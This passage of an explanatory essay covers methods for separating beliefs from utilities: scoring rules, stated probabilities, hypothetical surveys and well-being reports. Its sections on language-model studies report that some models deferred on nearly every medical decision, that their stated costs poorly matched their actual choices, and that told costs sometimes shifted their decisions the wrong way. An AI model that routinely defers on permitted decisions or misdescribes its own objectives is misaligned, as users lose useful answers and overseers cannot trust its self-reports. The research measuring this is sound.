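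This strategy replaces the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state with the assumption that people act on the probabilities they report. It still relies on the optimality assumption, because dividing by the right probability won't help if the wife misread the policy. It also can't show how much she wants her husband to recover, because her insurance decisions don't reveal that.

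### Beliefs as a starting point

Savage derived probabilities from preferences, whereas the statistician Morris DeGroot, in the 1970 textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions*, started from judgements that one event is at least as likely as another. DeGroot's axioms require, among other things, that a person can compare any two events and that no event is less likely than an impossible one. They also require that if A is at least as likely as B, and C is at least as likely as D, then "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or D", provided that A and C can't both happen and B and D can't both happen.

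To get numerical probabilities, DeGroot added a spinner that is equally likely to stop anywhere on its dial. If the wife thinks her husband's recovery is exactly as likely as the spinner stopping in the first three quarters of the dial, her probability is 0.75. This question involves no prize. Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel looks similar, but they would ask which of two bets she prefers, and her answer would depend on what the prize is worth to her in each state.

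Economists have been reluctant to rely on stated beliefs, because people lose nothing by giving careless answers and may not act on what they say. Charles Manski argued for asking anyway in a 2004 article, *Measuring Expectations*. Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, so they only have to infer preferences from choices. Manski pointed out that the inferred preferences are no more credible than that assumption.

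A survey question about beliefs can help explain a proposer's choice in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A proposer who offers $4 instead of $3 might be generous, or might fear that the other player would reject $3. Suppose the proposer is sure that the other player would accept $4, and so expects to keep $6. If the proposer says there is a 0.6 chance that the other player would accept $3, offering $3 would bring in only 0.6 × $7 = $4.20 on average, so self-interest explains the higher offer. If the proposer says the chance is 0.95, offering $3 would bring in $6.65 on average, so someone who cared only about average winnings would have offered $3.

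### Paying for accurate answers

Experimenters often pay people for accuracy to encourage them to take such questions seriously. They use a scoring rule, which *Dual Scoring* describes as a menu of payments, one for each probability the person could report. Under one common rule, the wife reports a probability r that her husband will recover. She receives 100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] dollars if he does and 100 × (1 − r²) dollars if he doesn't. Someone who wants to earn the most money on average should report their true probability.

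But suppose the wife's probability is 0.75 and a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers:

| Report | Payment if he recovers | Payment if he stays paralysed | Average payment | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | $93.75 | $43.75 | $81.25 | 221.9 |
| 0.90 | $99.00 | $19.00 | $79.00 | 227.5 |

She does best by reporting 0.90. Under this rule, her best report multiplies her true odds by the relative value of a dollar in the two states, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. The payment makes her report another bet, so it gives the same 0.90 that an analyst would have inferred from her insurance decision by assuming that a dollar was worth the same to her in both states.

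In an argument that Joseph Kadane first made with Robert Winkler in 1988, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, compare three ways of paying for a probability. An analyst can use a scoring rule, find the known-odds lottery that the person likes as much as a bet on the event, or find the price they put on a promissory note that pays if the event happens. All three reveal the true probability if utility is proportional to money. If it isn't, the results depend on whether the person has other stakes in the event:

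| Procedure | No other stakes | Other stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | True probability | Can be wrong |
| Scoring rule | True probability only as payments approach zero | Can be wrong |
| Promissory note | True probability only as payments approach zero | Can be wrong |

Suppose a farmer will have $50,000 if there is a drought and $100,000 otherwise, and the farmer's utility is the logarithm of wealth. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to the farmer in a drought. If the farmer thinks the probability of a drought is 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4, but someone who infers them from the farmer's small bets will get 2 to 4, a probability of 0.33. Making the bets smaller doesn't fix this, because the farmer's harvest is still at stake.

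Kadane and colleagues obtain particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium. For example, suppose experts can freely trade a security that pays $1 if there is a drought, and its price is 30 cents. An expert who thinks the chance of a drought is higher than 30% will buy the security until one more is worth exactly 30 cents to them, and an expert who thinks it is lower will sell until the same is true. After that, inferring their probabilities from small bets will give 0.3 for both, even if one believes 0.2 and the other 0.6.

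Curved utility also distorts scoring-rule reports, even when people have no other stake in the outcome. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that risk-averse people report probabilities close to uniform and risk-seeking people report very sharp ones, close to 0 or 1. Under the rule above, someone whose utility is the square root of the payment and whose probability is 0.8 should report about 0.74.

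An analyst can correct for this distortion. *Dual Scoring* shows how to infer beliefs from reports for two standard families of utility functions, and offers a two-step procedure in which people also truthfully report their risk aversion. Experimenters can also pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that only the value of that prize matters. But *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that this still assumes the prize is worth the same in every state. With this method, the wife would still report 0.90. According to *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010), theorists have proposed many procedures for recovering probabilities, but stress that these need strong extra assumptions or adjustments to what people report.

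An unpaid question avoids these distortions but relies on people to answer carefully and honestly. That seems reasonable when a researcher asks the wife, who has no reason to mislead them, but less so if her insurer asks, since she might expect her answer to affect the premium. The proxy method lets an analyst keep using real bets, but it needs its own assumptions about what the proxy means to her.

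### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied large language models using the strategy of measuring beliefs first. They described a patient and asked a model for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate prompt, they asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient, counting "no" as deferring, and what it would decide if it had to.

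They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four medical domains. Two domains used data from real patients: heart records from Columbia University Medical Center and a US government health survey that covers diabetes. The other two, on fever in children and crying in infants, used networks of probabilities that clinicians specified.

The researchers assumed that a false positive, a false negative and a deferral each have a fixed cost. If p is the stated probability of disease, the expected costs are

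diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

rule out: p × cost of a false negative

defer: cost of deferring.

The choice probabilities follow the softmax rule, which makes options with lower expected costs more likely. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. For a patient with a 0.3 probability of disease, the expected costs are 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out disease and 0.5 for deferring. The rule then predicts that the decision maker will defer 43 percent of the time, diagnose 35 percent and rule out disease 21 percent. A computer program searches for the costs that make the actual decisions most probable. Only the ratios between these costs can be interpreted independently of how random the choices are.

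To measure consistency, Yamin and colleagues counted how often a model's decision was the one with the lowest expected cost. They did this with the fitted costs and also with costs that the model gave when asked:

| Costs and prompt | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own stated costs | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Fitted costs, ordinary prompt | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
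| Fitted costs, prompt includes the model's stated probability | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Fitted costs, prompt includes the true probability | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs match the decisions much better than the stated ones, partly because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match those same decisions. A model can also achieve high consistency by following a simple habit. Under the ordinary prompt, some models deferred almost every time, which fits any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferring. We can't tell from those decisions how a model trades off false positives against false negatives.

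The models often overstated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, compared with the fitted costs. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at describing their own objectives. But their prompt asked what the costs *should* be in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A doctor could give an ideal answer to that question, behave differently, and still have good self-knowledge. The prompt also described deferral as ordering further testing, while the decision prompt asked only whether the model could decide. So the low figures in the top row show that stated costs predict decisions badly, but not why.

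The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but some moved too little and others too far. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning effort and 25 percent with minimal effort. DeepSeek's moved the wrong way more often than any other model's.

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a decision, as the separability assumption holds, giving a model the true probability should change its belief and leave its costs alone. In a further experiment, Yamin and colleagues used this assumption to predict how much each model's decisions would improve, but the predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Given the probability, the models behaved as if the cost of deferring had risen.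 At least for these models, an adviser who wants to correct beliefs without changing values can't assume that supplying a number will do only that.

All these cost estimates depend on the stated probabilities, but random errors in them matter little. Noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent changed the typical cost ratio under the ordinary prompt by at most 2.5 percent, and averaging five answers to the same question changed it by less than 2 percent. The researchers also cite a test of whether a stated probability captures everything the model has inferred about a patient. If it does, the true diagnosis shouldn't help predict the model's decision beyond what the stated probability already predicts. Probabilities from the simple prompt did better on this test than those from a prompt that mentioned costs.

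A systematic gap between the beliefs people state and those they act on would distort estimates of their values more than random error would. Similarly, a doctor who overestimates the risk of heart attacks misleads an analyst about how bad the doctor considers a missed one. Adding random noise to the stated probabilities can't reveal a systematic gap.

### Known odds instead of stated beliefs

An analyst might prefer to estimate beliefs and utilities together from choices, without asking about either. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied how well this works in a model where each outcome has the same utility in every state. That assumption rules out exact rescaling, so the remaining difficulty is mostly getting enough data.

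Suppose an option can lead to a bad, middling or good outcome, with utilities of 0, v and 1. Its expected utility is

(probability of the middling outcome × v) + probability of the good outcome.

The expected utility is 0.5 if the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3 and v is 0.5, but also if the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.3 and v is 0.8. Helzner's model applies the softmax rule to these expected utilities, with α measuring how closely choices follow them. Choices therefore give some evidence about the expected utilities but very little about which beliefs and values produced them. The model links beliefs about different options through the options' features, so a change in beliefs can't perfectly offset a change in utilities for every option. But the remaining differences are small and hard to detect in noisy choices.

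Helzner simulated 50 decision makers and tried to recover their parameters. The 90 percent intervals for α contained the true value in 45 cases and were fairly narrow over most of the range. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and errors in the two tended to occur together.

An extended model adds lotteries with known probabilities, whose expected utilities don't depend on the person's beliefs. Suppose each lottery gives either the good outcome or the bad one, and someone chooses an 80 percent chance of the good outcome over a 50 percent chance with odds of about 20 to 1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, and the expected utilities differ by 0.3, so α is about 10. If the same person chooses the middling outcome for certain over the 50 percent chance with odds of 7.4 to 1, then 10 × (v − 0.5) is about 2, so v, the utility of the middling outcome, is about 0.7. Helzner proves that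 a sufficiently varied set of lotteries identifies both α and the utilities.

With a realistic number of choices, the lotteries barely helped. In 100 simulations, Helzner compared 50 choices with unknown odds to 25 such choices plus 25 lottery choices. The lotteries narrowed the intervals for utilities by about 0.8 percent and had no detectable effect on the typical error. For α, the type of choice made no clear difference, but increasing the number of choices with unknown odds from 25 to 50 reduced the error by 27 percent. Lotteries designed to estimate the utilities precisely, like the two in the example above, might do better, and Helzner suggests trying them. The extended model also assumes that people follow expected utility equally closely whether or not they know the odds.

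Helzner then applied the version without lotteries to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024. They chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several urn gambles to take, making about 300 choices at each of five temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). No number of choices could have revealed their beliefs here, because the model of beliefs had 64 free parameters for the claims and 96 for the gambles, while the options supplied at most 29 independent comparisons.

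α could still be estimated. For GPT-4o, it fell as the temperature rose, and the probability of a downward trend was 0.99 for the claims and 0.98 for the gambles. The results for Claude were inconclusive. In the claims task, the study could reliably have detected only a trend of about 36 units of α per unit of temperature or more, which is larger than the 25 found for GPT-4o.

These results show how much a measure of consistency can differ from a measure of values. Helzner points out that a decision maker who dislikes unknown odds could get a high α, because the model can represent the dislike as pessimistic beliefs. Yamin and colleagues could estimate costs from a modest number of decisions mainly because they had asked for the probabilities, which meant they had to trust the answers.

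### What people say they would do

Analysts can also use surveys to ask what people would do in circumstances they have never faced, or how likely they would be to do it. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, trace the case for asking about likelihood to a 1990 article by Manski.

Suppose 40 percent of workers say they will retire within two years and 60 percent say they won't. Even if everyone is honest and well calibrated, "yes" may mean only that the chance of retiring is at least one half, and "no" that it is at most one half. The share who retire could then be anywhere from 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent. If workers gave probabilities instead, the average would be a single forecast of that share.

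People often don't do what they say they would. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they or others actually paid under the same procedure. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, and in some studies it was far higher. But Méango and colleagues cite studies in which hypothetical and real choices about jobs led to similar estimates of people's preferences.

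Méango and colleagues propose a way to use people's answers to hypothetical survey questions without assuming the answers are accurate. They want to know how poor health affects the decision to stop working. Comparing healthy and unhealthy people could mislead, because people who dislike work may also be less healthy. They therefore use the survey answers to sort people into types, then compare the actual choices of people of the same type.

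Suppose half of all workers are keen and half are reluctant, and poor health is more common among the reluctant:

| Type | Share in poor health | Stop working if in good health | Stop working if in poor health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Reluctant | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Among workers in poor health, 50 percent stop working, compared with 20 percent of those in good health. The true effect of poor health is 10 percentage points for keen workers and 20 for reluctant ones, an average of 15, so the 30-point difference is twice the true average effect. An analyst who can tell the types apart can easily correct this by finding the effect within each type and averaging the two. The workers' answers can be badly wrong and still sort them correctly. For example, they would do so if keen workers put their chance of stopping in poor health at 40 percent and reluctant workers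 put theirs at 90 percent.

The method relaxes the assumption that people in different circumstances have similar tastes. It assumes instead that the same traits influence both the answers and the choices, that nothing else links people's health to how they would choose, and that people with different traits answer differently. The method fails if reluctant workers, out of embarrassment, give the same answers as keen ones.

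Often the hypothetical answers and the real choices come from different surveys, so the analyst can't match them person by person. Méango and colleagues show how to calculate the range of effects that fits both. In the example, the analyst would know that three quarters of the people in poor health are reluctant and that half stopped working, but not how those two groups overlap. The average effect of poor health could then be anywhere from about 3 to 52 percentage points, a wide range that still excludes zero.

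The researchers applied their method to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In 2016, some participants under 65 estimated their chances of working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. In 2018, the survey recorded what had happened. The hypothetical answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices implied a smaller effect, though it was stronger for people in their fifties than for those closer to retirement. Combining the two sources gave results close to those from actual choices alone.

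Méango and colleagues infer that exaggeration in the hypothetical answers mattered more here than differences between healthy and unhealthy people. This inference assumes that the answers capture the relevant traits. The close agreement can't confirm that assumption, because sorting people by their answers would also leave the estimate almost unchanged if the answers captured nothing relevant.

Even at its best, this method estimates what people would do in other circumstances, without separating their beliefs from their utilities. A worker may plan to stop working if they were in poor health because work would be more unpleasant, or because they would expect to have fewer years left to enjoy retirement.

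### How people say they feel

Reports of happiness or satisfaction can let us compare two states directly, which bets and stated probabilities can't. We could ask the wife how satisfied she is with her life now, and again if her husband recovers. If she uses the same scale both times, we can compare her answers, and the comparison will include the value of the recovery itself.

In 2013, the economists Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo used well-being reports, also from the Health and Retirement Study, to study how health changes the value of money. They asked whether the gap in reported well-being between richer and poorer people narrows as health gets worse. Their central estimate was that a one-standard-deviation rise in the number of chronic diseases makes extra spending 10 to 25 percent less valuable than with no chronic disease.

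If the wife's utility changed by a similar amount when her husband stayed ill, her insurance decision would imply a probability of recovery between 0.87 and 0.89, close to the 0.90 from assuming no change. The estimate is about people's own illnesses and averages over many people, so it can't rule out that a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. It replaces the conventional assumption of no change with a measurement, but that measurement assumes that sick and healthy people mean the same thing when they describe how they feel. Someone who has adapted to an illness may call a day good that they would once have called bad.

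Well-being reports can also test the optimality assumption. A daily smoker's choices suggest that a higher cigarette tax would make them worse off. In 2005 Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan compared reported happiness across American states and Canadian provinces as cigarette taxes changed. Higher taxes made likely smokers happier, which makes sense if some smokers want to quit and the tax helps them.

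This reading treats happiness as what smokers ultimately want, which may not be true of every choice. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people in 2012 which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The answers usually agreed but differed systematically. People's choices also reflected their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their families' happiness.

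Those choices were hypothetical, but the same group later studied real ones by surveying several hundred American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings and their predictions of their own well-being implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige. Predictions of overall life satisfaction implied trade-offs closer to those in the rankings than predictions of day-to-day happiness did. A student who ranks a prestigious hospital above one where they expect to be happier may be making a mistake, or may care about prestige for its own sake. The survey can show this conflict, but an analyst needs a normative assumption to decide which answers reflect what the student values.
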